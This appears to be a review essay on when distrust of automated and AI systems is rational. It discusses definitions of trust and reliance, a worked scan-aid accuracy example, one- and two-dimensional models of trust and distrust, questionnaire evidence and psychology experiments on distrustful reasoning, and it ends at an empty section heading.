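# The value of distrust in human-AI interaction: when doubting an automated system is the rational response

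## Trust, distrust and reliance

Distrusting an automated system means hesitating to rely on it and being ready to check its output. People who use AI systems, and people whose treatment, credit or liberty depends on them, must repeatedly judge how much to doubt an output. Researchers in psychology, engineering and philosophy have usually studied this judgment in terms of trust. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) point out that scholars have studied distrust much less and have mostly treated it as the opposite of trust.

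NarxCare, a set of algorithms widely used in the United States, produces a score that predicts how likely a patient is to misuse pain medication or become addicted to it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) uses NarxCare to show how software can affect trust between two people, since what a physician makes of the score affects how far he believes the patient. A patient might report severe pain, ask for an opioid and say she has never misused anything, yet have a high score. The physician may feed an addiction if he dismisses an accurate score, or leave someone in real pain untreated if he accepts a wrong one. The patient has at least as much at stake as he does, although she never uses the software.

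### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most later work on trust starts from a definition in management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because the trustor (the person who trusts) expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Under this definition, the trustor must have something to lose. The definition also distinguishes trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it.

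Mayer and his co-authors also separated trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, so his staff keep bad news from him. The distinction matters for machines because a system can likewise behave the same way every time and still give its users no reason to trust it.

Their definition, however, covers only parties whom the trustor sees as acting with a will of their own. Lee and See dropped that condition in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review from engineering psychology. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Applied to AI, the two traditions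 are similar enough to support a short working definition, which Peters and Visser (2023) also give in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*: trust is the willingness to rely on a system under risk and uncertainty.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that justify trusting the system for a given task. Reliance is the act of following the system's output. An observer can see whether someone relies on a system but has to infer whether they trust it.

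Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means following an output that is wrong. Lee and See give the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. In Lee and See's example of people refusing useful automation, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Both terms, as defined here, describe the outcome of a decision. They do not imply that the person was careless, since someone can follow a very good system for very good reasons and still encounter one of its rare errors.

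Trust, trustworthiness and reliance often travel together, and it is tempting to read one off another. Each can turn up alone:

- **Trust without trustworthiness.** Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Durán and Pozzi think it very likely that her patients trusted her, because they did not know.
- **Trustworthiness without trust.** A listener's prejudice about someone's gender, race or class can lead the listener to disbelieve a person who deserves belief. Peters and Visser make the corresponding point about AI: not everyone will trust even the most trustworthy model in every case.
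- **Trust without reliance.** An operator may trust an automatic controller, intend to use it, and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.
- **Reliance without trust.** In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A lack of alternatives can have the same effect.

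Usage figures can be weak evidence of trust, because people may rely on a system they don't trust. If a hospital requires its physicians to follow a risk score, high compliance provides very little evidence about whether they trust it.

### How distrust differs from not relying

In this report, distrust means being hesitant to rely on a system, wary of it and ready to check it, because one expects that it may fail or work against one's interests. Someone with no view about a system lacks this expectation and so does not distrust it.

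Older work often uses "distrust" differently. Lee and See plot a system's capability against the user's trust, and call the region where trust falls short of capability "distrust". On that usage, distrust is a mistake by definition. That seems a poor fit for ordinary speech, in which people can rightly distrust swindlers, and it rules out asking when distrust is justified. In this report, "warranted distrust" means distrust that rests on good evidence that the system is untrustworthy for the task. Distrust without such evidence is unwarranted, even if the system fails. Distrust also doesn't have to be the low end of a scale of trust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed a framework in which both can exist in one relationship at once.

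Not relying on something is a much wider category than distrusting it. Durán and Pozzi, following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, point out that a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car, because car repair is not the physician's job. Similarly, a physician who never opens NarxCare because he treats only sprained ankles neither trusts nor distrusts the software.

People also sometimes rely on what they distrust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, gives the example of someone who must cross a shaky wooden bridge to escape a hungry tiger. The person relies on the bridge but tests every plank. Viehoff is unsure whether every account allows this. If relying on someone means acting on the supposition that they will come through, and distrusting them means choosing not to rely on them, then nobody can do both. But people often do both with machines, as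 when a driver follows the satellite navigation while checking the road signs. A definition that ruled this out would exclude the form of distrust that users most need, so the definition above requires hesitance and checking but leaves open whether the person relies on the system in the end.

General scepticism is different from distrust. Mayer and colleagues describe a "propensity to trust", a stable trait that a person carries from one situation to the next, and note that some people are unwilling to trust in most situations whatever the circumstances. We can learn very little about a machine from such a trait. At its extreme, general scepticism means doubting everything at once, which Paaßen and colleagues set aside as practically unfeasible. Distrust is directed at a particular system doing a particular task, so a user can sensibly trust a model on the kind of case it was trained for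 and distrust it on other cases.

### Whether people can distrust a machine at all

Many philosophers would object that it is a confusion to speak of trusting or distrusting machines. Annette Baier's 1986 essay, from which much of the modern debate descends, treated trust as something between people. The stock example, as Viehoff tells it, is Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that the people of Königsberg supposedly relied on it to plan their own day. They relied on Kant but did not trust him, since he had made them no promise and his walk had nothing to do with them. On Baier's view, trusting people requires assuming their goodwill. On Hawley's 2014 account, we trust people when we believe they will meet a commitment they have, and we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but choose not to rely on them to meet it.

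The usual test is how people feel when things go wrong. A friend who gives away a secret has betrayed someone, and that person may demand an apology. A car that will not start on a cold morning is merely a disappointment. Paaßen and colleagues draw on a 2023 article by Freiman for the resulting claim that trust in an artefact is a category mistake, and that what people have towards technology is reliance, a way of acting in light of the probability that it will work. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject the conclusion, lay the argument out in three steps:

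1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the trustor, or keeps to moral obligations.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that asking whether AI systems are trustworthy makes no sense, like asking what colour a number is. This differs from claiming that they are untrustworthy, because it rules out distrust as well as trust. If the argument works, the physician may decline to use the NarxCare score, but he cannot distrust it.

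One reply appeals to the people who make and run the machine, who do have motives and obligations and can break commitments. In Nickel's 2022 version for medical AI, a user really does trust the diagnostic tool and expects it to serve its purpose, but blames its designer when it fails. Viehoff doubts that this rescues trust in the tool. If the engineer let me down, a critic will say, then I trusted the engineer. The critic has a point, but it only slightly weakens the case for distrust. The patient with the high score has good reason to ask who sells the tool and who decided to use it, and she can distrust those people on any theory of trust.

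The reply does not settle whether the physician should doubt this particular score. Even honest and competent people build systems that fail on some patients, so a physician who knows the makers have both qualities still needs an attitude towards the output itself.

A second reply uses a thinner notion of trust, which doesn't require the machine to have feelings. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed in 2020 that to trust a system is to be willing to rely on it without gathering further information about whether it can do the job. Nguyen defined trust in 2022 as unquestioning reliance, which people can place even in a climbing rope or the ground underfoot. Distrust is then the habit of continuing to question whether the system will do its job and to monitor it.

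On the thin notion, the people of Königsberg would count as trusting Kant once they stopped checking whether he was on time, which Baier's followers deny. Viehoff also reports apparent counterexamples from Gordon, in which one person seems to trust another while monitoring them. Both difficulties concern trust between people, so they are acceptable in a notion meant for machines.

Viehoff also discusses a more practical worry, raised by Ryan and by Al, that talk of trusting AI makes people credit it with qualities it lacks and lets companies evade responsibility. Viehoff answers that if we rule out the word "trust" for machines, we lose "distrust" as well. Some people more or less have to use a large company's product even though the company's aims may diverge from theirs. They benefit from being able to say that they distrust the product, which is stronger than saying they would rather not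 use it. Viehoff admits that whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how people would in fact use the words, which is hard to predict. The argument still seems persuasive, provided that the blame stays with human beings.

Other defences of trust in machines are weaker. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues among other things that scepticism about the idea is counterintuitive, and cites a Google Scholar search that returned about 2,540 results on trust and artificial agents since 2020. Those results show that many people write about the subject, but they could all be making the same category mistake.

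From here on, "trust" and "distrust" have the thin sense when applied to a system. They don't imply that the machine has goodwill or commitments, or that it can betray anyone. In the definition of distrust, "work against one's interests" refers to the purposes of the people who build, sell or deploy the system. Distrust of those people can have its full moral sense.

### A running example

To see when doubt is worthwhile, imagine a hospital with a program that checks scans and either raises an alarm or clears the patient. It checks scans from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. Its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients for whom it raises an alarm, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, is also 90%.

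It therefore catches 45 of the 50 ill patients and misses 5. It clears 855 of the 950 healthy patients and raises a false alarm for the other 95.

| | Alarm | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The aid classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly (90%). Yet 95 of its 140 alarms are false (68%), while only 5 of the 860 patients it clears are ill (0.58%). The 90% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared everyone without looking at any scans would be right 95% of the time and would find none of the ill patients.

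Sensitivity and specificity describe how likely the aid is to be right given the patient's true condition. The radiologist needs the reverse, because she sees the aid's output and wants to know the patient's condition. If she always follows the aid, she over-relies 100 times, treating 95 healthy patients as ill and sending 5 ill patients home. If she gets tired of false alarms and ignores every alarm, she will be right about the alarms roughly twice as often as she is wrong (95 times against 45), but all 50 ill patients will go home.

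## Why distrust is counted as a complement to trust

If the radiologist follows the scan aid every time, she makes 100 mistakes. Suppose she trusts it a little less, following it for four patients in five, picked at random, and doing the opposite for the fifth. She now repeats only 80 of its errors, but she also overrules 180 correct outputs, so her mistakes rise to 260. She makes more mistakes because lowering her trust didn't help her tell which outputs were wrong.

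Peters and Visser rest their case for distrust on this problem. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) repeat it in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of experiments on AI and explainable AI ("XAI", meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on a system appropriately when they avoid both under-reliance and over-reliance.
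2. Trust is a willingness to rely, so more trust reduces under-reliance.
3. Less trust reduces over-reliance, but only by reducing reliance across the board.
4. To avoid that cost, people must hold back when the output is wrong and only then. They therefore need to be able to find reasons not to rely.
5. Trust does not supply those reasons, since on Mayer and colleagues' definition it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".
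6. Distrust involves wariness and monitoring, so people need some of it alongside their trust.

Many researchers would say they already aim for "appropriate" trust, which rules out trusting a bad output. Peters and Visser think this leaves open whether a person simply doesn't trust the output or actively distrusts it, and only someone who distrusts it will look for the fault.

The point about lowering trust across the board is right, and well-aimed doubt can catch many more errors. Suppose the radiologist has time to re-examine 140 patients and always gets the right answer when she does. She will find about 14 of the aid's errors if she picks the patients at random, but 95 if she picks the 140 with alarms.

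The appeal to Mayer and colleagues' definition is weaker. "Irrespective" means that trust can exist with or without monitoring, so a person who trusts may still monitor. From this, Peters and Visser can conclude that trust doesn't guarantee a search for errors, but not that trust discourages one.

A larger gap in the argument is that people can need to find errors without needing distrust. Finding errors takes skill or information, whereas distrust is an attitude. A radiologist who is equally wary of every output will check everything or reject everything, which brings back under-reliance. One who isn't wary at all could still do well if the software flagged the doubtful scans for her. Distrust gives people a reason to look for errors, but they also need to know where to look. The argument therefore supports the claim that people need both a motive and a means for finding errors, and that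 trust includes neither.

Peters and Visser also point out that a trust questionnaire alone cannot show whether a tool helps people spot false statements in a chatbot's answers. If the tool works, trust scores might fall because users now notice errors. Scores might also stay the same because the tool affects only users' wariness, or rise because users feel safer relying on answers they can examine.

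### Three models of trust and distrust

All of this assumes that a person can trust and distrust a system at once. Researchers disagree about whether that is possible and have proposed three different models.

In the one-scale model, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, so high trust is the same thing as low distrust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, count Mayer and colleagues among those who hold this view. Most work on automation and AI built on Mayer and colleagues, which Peters and Visser think is partly why the field has paid so little attention to distrust.

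A neutral-zone model keeps the single line from trust to distrust but adds a middle stretch, which we can call suspicion, where people suspend judgment. A physician who hears that a scan aid failed at another hospital may stop trusting it without yet expecting it to fail at his own. On this model, he is suspicious of the aid, but he still can't trust and distrust it at the same time.

The two-dimensional model of Lewicki, McAllister and Bies puts trust and distrust on separate scales, each running from low to high. In their account, trust depends on whether a person expects beneficial actions from the other party, and distrust depends on whether they expect harmful ones. Someone who doesn't expect benefit merely lacks confidence, while someone who expects harm is vigilant. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had earlier argued that both attitudes help people cope with uncertainty. People who trust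 act without considering bad outcomes, while people who distrust focus on those outcomes and protect themselves.

Two scales allow four combinations. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, illustrate them with someone who uses a chatbot:

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | She has never used a chatbot and has no basis for a judgment. | It gave her bad scientific references, and she now avoids it or double-checks everything. |
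| **High trust** | She has seen it write excellent poems and expects the rest of its work to be as good. | She uses it for poems and always checks its references. |

The user with high trust and low distrust is right about the poems but likely to over-rely on the references. The user with low trust and high distrust may miss out on the poems, though she is right about the references. Scharowski and colleagues think high trust with high distrust is best, provided each attitude matches what the system can do.

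But their example doesn't need two dimensions. The user trusts the chatbot with one task and distrusts it with another, so one scale is enough if she has a separate position on it for each task. The same is true of a human example from McKnight and Chervany, the wartime cooperation of Roosevelt and Stalin, if each leader trusted the other on some matters and distrusted him on others.

A harder case is one in which trust and distrust apply to the same piece of work. Suppose a programmer lets an AI assistant write most of her code because the code is usually good, but tests every piece before using it because a rare failure would be expensive. Her behavior fits Lewicki and colleagues' description of high trust combined with high distrust, in which people pursue opportunities while continually monitoring the risks.

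Whether she trusts the assistant depends on the definition. On Nguyen's account, trust is unquestioning reliance, so she doesn't trust it. If trust is a willingness to rely on something despite risk, she can trust the assistant and still check its work, but only if her checks are imperfect. If the tests caught every error, the assistant's mistakes would pose hardly any risk to her, and it would be more natural to say that she trusts the tests. Combining trust with checking therefore makes most sense when people check what they can and knowingly accept the remaining risk, as they do in a lot of ordinary work with AI.

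### What researchers have measured

Researchers have seldom measured distrust in AI. Scharowski and colleagues cite a review by Ueno and colleagues for the estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report it. In *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023), Scharowski and Perrig searched the ACM Digital Library, a large computing database, and got 280 hits for trust in AI and six for distrust. They counted keywords and abstracts, so the figures show what researchers write about rather than the share of studies that measure distrust.

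Some of the neglect of distrust happens after researchers have collected the data. The most popular questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 128 most cited articles and found that 17 used it. Seven of the scale's 12 items concern trust ("I am confident in the system") and five concern distrust. Researchers often reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 into a single trust score, which discards the separate measure of distrust.

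Researchers haven't ignored over-reliance, however. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that several articles tried to capture excessive trust and that researchers often overlooked insufficient trust. Peters and Visser's complaint is therefore best read as the narrower one that researchers have rarely measured the wariness that might stop people from trusting too much.

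Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the single score makes sense. They recruited 1,485 people in the United States and showed each of them a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the 12-item questionnaire after each video.

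The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests how many hidden quantities are needed to explain why answers to the items rise and fall together. They compared a model with one factor against a model with separate factors for trust and distrust. The table gives three standard measures of how well each model fits. Lower values are better for RMSEA and SRMR, which measure misfit. CFI measures improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated, so higher values are better.

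| Measure | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The two-factor model fits better on every measure, although it still misses the target for RMSEA. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 and concluded that there was only one scale. Noise in the answers weakens any correlation, but correcting for it with the reliabilities Scharowski and colleagues report only strengthens this one to about −0.77.

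One recommendation is that researchers average the trust items and the distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any, and report both scores. If the distrust items are instead reversed and averaged with the trust items, someone who answers 6 out of 7 to every item gets a combined score of 4.3, and someone who answers 2 to every item gets 3.7. Both scores are near the midpoint, although the first person reports high trust and high distrust and the second reports little of either.

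The averages give less support to treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. Viewers of the bad chatbot gave trust scores 2.57 points lower than viewers of the good one, and distrust scores 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. This is almost exactly what we would expect if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. But the videos showed systems that worked either well or very badly, so few viewers had reason to feel high trust and high distrust together. Viewers also only watched the systems and did not have to decide whether to rely on them, so the study cannot show whether people with high distrust scores check more.

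### Newer evidence

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) introduced a questionnaire, the Human–AI Trust Scale, and grouped respondents by their patterns of answers. The groups differed in how they combined belief in a system's competence, emotional trust and perceived risk. This fits the view that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, although perceived risk isn't quite the same as distrust. A person may find a task dangerous without particularly doubting the system that performs it.

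*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) also settled on two factors for another trust questionnaire: trust in a system's human-like qualities, such as caring about users, and trust in its functioning. Neither factor is distrust. Factor analysis can only find what the items cover, so a questionnaire with no items about wariness will not reveal a wariness factor, however wary the respondents are.

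A single question can also fail to separate distrust from disuse. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study in which 63 people tried a system that helps with literature reviews, then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average answer was 3.02 out of 5, and 22 people chose 4 or 5. The high answers are worrying, since nobody had completed a full review with the system. The low answers are hard to interpret, because a 1 could come from someone who planned to use every summary and check it or from someone who planned never to use the system again.

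Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, studied about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI, from November 2022 to June 2025, instead of questionnaire answers. Crowd workers labelled a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. The model classed 31% of posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and only 1% as both.

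The Reddit figures are weak evidence on whether people often trust and distrust AI at once. In the hand-labelled sample, 67 of 2,227 posts (3%) expressed both. The model found only 15% of such posts in a test set that held about 13 of them. The researchers had also discarded posts on which fewer than three of five workers agreed, and mixed posts are probably the ones that divide readers most. The figures also count posts rather than people, so someone who praises a chatbot's poems on Monday and complains about its references on Tuesday has written one trusting post and one distrusting post.

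### The case for a single scale

A defender of the one-scale model can set the questionnaires aside and ask what a rational person needs in order to decide. The answer seems to be the probability that the output is wrong and the costs of each mistake. If *p* is the probability of error, *L* the loss from following a wrong output and *M* the loss from rejecting a right one, a person who must do one or the other should follow the output when

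*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *M*.

A patient whom the scan aid has cleared has a 0.58% chance of being ill. Count the harm of treating a healthy patient as 1. If sending an ill patient home is 100 times as bad, the expected harm is 0.58 from following the aid and 0.99 from treating her anyway, so the physician should follow the aid. If it is 200 times as bad, the expected harm from following the aid is 1.16, and he should treat her. Hope and fear both enter the calculation, as good and bad outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this view, "trust" and "distrust" are just names for the two sides of a threshold.

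The defender can then attribute the two factors to the questionnaire's wording. Scharowski and Perrig report a complaint by Schoorman and colleagues that researchers on distrust have simply reversed measures of trust. Negatively worded items can split a questionnaire into two factors even when it measures only one thing. Careless respondents miss the negative wording, and one study that Scharowski and Perrig cite found that the result can be distorted when only 10% of respondents are careless. Even careful respondents may read an item differently from the researcher who wrote it, and people with no strong opinion may mildly agree with both "reliable" and "unreliable". A well-known questionnaire about whether software is easy to use also split into positive and negative factors, and Lewis and Sauro advised researchers to keep treating it as a single scale.

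The automation questionnaire is especially vulnerable to this problem because all its trust items are positive and all its distrust items are negative. As further evidence, Scharowski and colleagues note that trust and distrust relate differently to emotion. Pleasant feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, so distrust was not simply the reverse of trust. But a tendency to give high ratings to everything would raise both correlations and could produce the same pattern.

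Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the wording problem. They answer that researchers have to use theory to decide how many dimensions there are, and that the theory of trust, unlike the theory of usability, gives good grounds for two. This is reasonable, but if we need the theory to show that the two factors are real, the factors can't do much to support the theory. That support would be useful, because Visser and colleagues report a criticism by Vaske that work on two dimensions mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them.

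Questionnaire items that vary wording separately from meaning would better test the artefact explanation. For example, "The AI is not reliable" is negatively worded but only denies trust, while "I keep an eye on the AI's answers" is positively worded and expresses wariness. If answers to such items grouped by meaning rather than by wording, the artefact explanation would be less plausible.

Those who treat trust and distrust as two dimensions also reply to the decision theorist that a single number doesn't show whether a person is watching for errors. Suppose a newcomer guesses that a chatbot invents one reference in ten, and a librarian gives the same estimate after checking 2,000 of its references and finding 200 false ones. They seem to be in very different states of mind even though they have the same *p*.

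The obvious rejoinder is to add uncertainty about the estimate. The newcomer's true figure could be almost anything, while the librarian can be fairly confident of a rate between 9% and 11%. This does capture the difference between knowing a system and not knowing it, which was the difference between low trust with low distrust and the other combinations. (It also means that the one-scale view now needs two numbers, though neither of them is distrust.)

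But someone can be watchful without being uncertain about the rate. The librarian is almost sure of the rate, and that is why she checks each reference before she prints it. The decision theorist can accept this, because checking is a third option besides following and rejecting, and the librarian should choose it when the harm it would prevent outweighs the time it takes. A perfectly rational librarian can work this out without a separate quantity of distrust.

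Two librarians might expect the same error rate from an AI system, with the same confidence and the same amount at stake, and one might check the references it supplies while the other prints them unchecked because he is in a hurry or because they look convincing. People don't always act on their estimates, and some experiments suggest that a distrustful state of mind changes how people think as well as what they expect. Distrust may therefore help predict who checks, even though it adds nothing to an ideal calculation. This seems to be the best reason for treating it as something separate.

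Researchers might not need a distrust questionnaire if they can observe people's checking or mistakes directly. Visser and colleagues highlight work by Wang and Yin, who compared people's choices with the correct answers and counted over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In one of their experiments, showing people which features mattered most to a model reduced under-reliance but slightly increased over-reliance. Researchers using a single trust score could easily have missed this trade-off.

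The useful test would compare people who have equal trust scores to see whether those with higher distrust scores do more checking. Peters and Visser note that Benamati and colleagues, in their study of online bank customers, used intention to use the service as their only outcome but suggested monitoring as a suitable outcome for distrust. A separate distrust score is worth keeping if it predicts who checks; otherwise, a trust score and a record of what people checked would be enough.

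## How a distrustful state of mind changes reasoning

Two people who expect the same error rate from a system may still think differently about its next output. Social psychologists have studied such differences by putting some people into a distrustful state and others into a trusting one, then giving both groups the same task.

One explanation is that someone who trusts a speaker takes the message as true and thinks of things that fit it, while someone who distrusts the speaker also considers that the message may be false and thinks of things that conflict with it. A buyer who trusts a car dealer sees shiny red paint and infers that the car runs well, but a buyer who distrusts him wonders what the paint is hiding. *The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008) gives a version of this example and describes distrust as a signal that things may not be as they appear. People who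 get this signal avoid their usual way of solving a problem, because a deceiver would expect them to use it.

On this account, distrust doesn't need a target. It can linger after an earlier deception or come from a cue such as a tense voice, and the person may not notice it. Most of the experiments below create this "unfocused" distrust and then give people an unrelated task, so any change in their thinking can't simply be a rejection of claims from a source they dislike.

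Paaßen and colleagues cite *The value of distrust* to support the view that people can trust and distrust the same system at the same time. The support is weak because Schul and his co-authors call trust the opposite of distrust.

### Opposites and unusual rules

In *Encoding under trust and distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) showed people single words as messages, each with a signal of either trust or distrust, and measured which related words then came to mind more easily. "Dark" made it easier to recognise "night" when shown with a trust signal, but "light" when shown with a distrust signal. The pattern held across three experiments, even when people had no chance to prepare a strategy. The researchers concluded that distrust automatically leads people to consider what would follow if the information were false.

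This is good evidence that opposites come to mind, but much weaker evidence that people weigh them. Thinking of "light" on reading "dark" does not yet involve doubt, and Mayer (2010) points out in *Suspicious Spirits, Flexible Minds* that an opposite is sometimes the first thing people think of anyway.

The 2008 experiments tested something closer to reasoning. In two of them, people repeatedly predicted an outcome from two scores and learned the true outcome after each guess. An example would be predicting applicants' job performance from their motivation and education. Under a routine rule, performance rises with both scores, while under an unusual rule it rises with motivation but falls with education. Brehmer had earlier found that people think routine rules are more common and learn them more easily. In the third experiment, people formed an impression of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy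 face and then solved matchstick arithmetic puzzles.

Mayer reports that people in a distrustful state did better than the control group when the unusual rule was correct and worse when the routine rule was correct. They also changed strategy more readily when their first rule failed. Distrust therefore seems to help when appearances mislead, but a person who looks for a hidden pattern in an ordinary situation can easily miss the obvious one.

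### Creativity and memory

Mayer and Mussweiler (2011) then tested in four experiments whether the same habit of mind would make people more creative. In three of them, the German word for "distrust" or "trust" flashed on a screen for 12 to 16 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it. In the other, people rearranged scrambled sentences that contained words such as "suspicion" or "reliable". Participants in the first two experiments had two minutes to think of new uses for a newspaper. Two judges then rated the originality of each idea without knowing which group it came from.

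| Participants | Measure | Distrust | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, split between two settings | Originality of ideas sent to a stranger (1–5) | 1.41 | 1.68 (trust) |
| | Originality of ideas kept private (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.43 (trust) |
| 57 | Originality of ideas kept private (1–5) | 1.48 | 1.32 (trust and neutral) |
| 56 | Rating of odd examples, such as a camel as a "vehicle" (0–9) | 3.35 | 2.56 (trust and neutral) |
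| 47 | Extra time to recognise a word after a loosely related word rather than a closely related one | −4 ms | 36 ms (trust) |

Distrust made people's ideas less original when they believed a stranger would see them, but more original when the ideas stayed private. Mayer argues that suspicious people think more flexibly but share less. In the second and third experiments, the distrustful group scored 0.66 standard deviations above the other two groups combined. In the first and last experiments, the predicted pattern accounted for about 9% and 11% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. If these effects are real, they are reasonably large.

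The evidence that these effects are real is rather thin. In the first experiment, each private group had about 16 people, and comparing those two groups alone gives a p-value of roughly 0.1, so chance could easily explain the private advantage. Across the four experiments, the p-values for the main predictions were all 0.02 or 0.03. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, each experiment of this size would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only 60 to 65% of the time, and all four would reach it about once in six attempts. This suggests that the true effects are probably smaller than the measured ones, though it doesn't show that they are absent.

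Later experiments extended the idea to new tasks. Posten and Mussweiler (2013), in *When Distrust Frees Your Mind*, found that people stereotyped others less after dealing with someone untrustworthy. This conceptual replication, which tested the same idea with a different procedure, makes the idea more plausible. But if it had failed, a defender of the idea could have blamed the new procedure, so repeating the original procedures with several hundred people would be a harder test.

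Posten and Gino (2021), in *How Trust and Distrust Shape Perception and Memory*, found across nine studies that trust led to worse memory than distrust. In the first study, trusting people accepted more misinformation. In the two studies that included a control group, that group also remembered better than the trusting group, so trust may have impaired memory and distrust may have done little to improve it. This does not fit well with the work of Mayer, who treats trust as people's normal state and expects a neutral group to behave like a trusting one. In her second experiment, the two groups did score about the same (1.36 and 1.29). If people are normally about as careful as the distrustful group in the memory studies, making them more distrustful may not help them much.

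The data behind the memory studies also warrant some caution. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors disclose where their papers' data came from, Posten states that Gino did not collect the data for any of the nine studies. But she left blank the questions about whether she had access to the raw data and whether anyone could use the available data to reproduce the results.

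### Why distrust can lead to false beliefs

Mayer called distrust a double-edged sword because it protects people from exploitation but makes cooperation harder. Ruth Mayo, one of the psychologists behind the 2004 and 2008 experiments, argues in *Cognition is a matter of trust* that the alternatives people think of when they are distrustful weaken the influence of the original idea, which is useful if that idea was false. But in *Trust or distrust?* (2024), she argues that distrust can also make people believe disinformation.

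The paradox is clearer when the message is true. Suppose a physician correctly tells a patient that her scan is clear. If she distrusts him, she thinks of reasons why it might not be, such as a hospital that wants to save money on treatment. She has then rejected something true and may also have accepted a false explanation. The habit of asking "what if this is false?" about what she is told doesn't by itself lead her to ask the same about her alternative.

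Mayo proposes that people aim for neither trust nor distrust. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Trust or Distrust?* (2023), a press statement about the review, calls her alternative a "Cartesian mindset", in which people pause to judge whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. Negotiation research provides some support for this. In *Suspending judgment to create value* (2010), people who were merely suspicious, meaning unsure of someone's motives, were more willing to seek information. People who are already convinced that a claim is false have less reason to look into it.

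One objection is that people cannot consider a claim before believing it. Spinoza held that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes extra effort afterwards. Descartes held that people can understand a claim without believing or rejecting it. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, describes an experiment that favours Spinoza. Distracted participants read a fictional police report in which some details were labelled as false. They still recommended shorter sentences when those details favoured the accused and longer ones when they incriminated him.

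If Spinoza is right, people pause only after briefly believing a claim. This weakens Mayo's proposal only a little, since a patient or physician can still pause before acting. But the pause would then take effort and would be likely to fail when people are busy.

A second reply is that most of the experiments behind Spinoza's view used claims that participants had no knowledge to check against. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note in *You don't have to believe* that participants typically learned made-up facts, for example about an imaginary animal called a "glark". A radiologist who knows that a patient's organ has been removed is much better able to reject a report of a new tumour in it. Mayo (2019), in *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, also reviews evidence that people can reject false information spontaneously.

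The value of pausing to doubt a statement depends heavily on what a person already knows. Suppose that 90 of 100 statements are true. Someone who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes, and someone who rejects them all makes 90. Someone who pauses over each statement and judges it correctly 80% of the time accepts 2 false statements and rejects 18 true ones. She makes 20 mistakes, twice as many as the person who accepted everything. If all mistakes are equally bad, she has to be right more than 90% of the time to do better than accepting everything. If accepting a falsehood is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a truth, she does better even at 80%. When a source is usually right, a person who knows little about the subject may therefore do worse by pausing than by accepting everything.

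### From deceptive people to faulty machines

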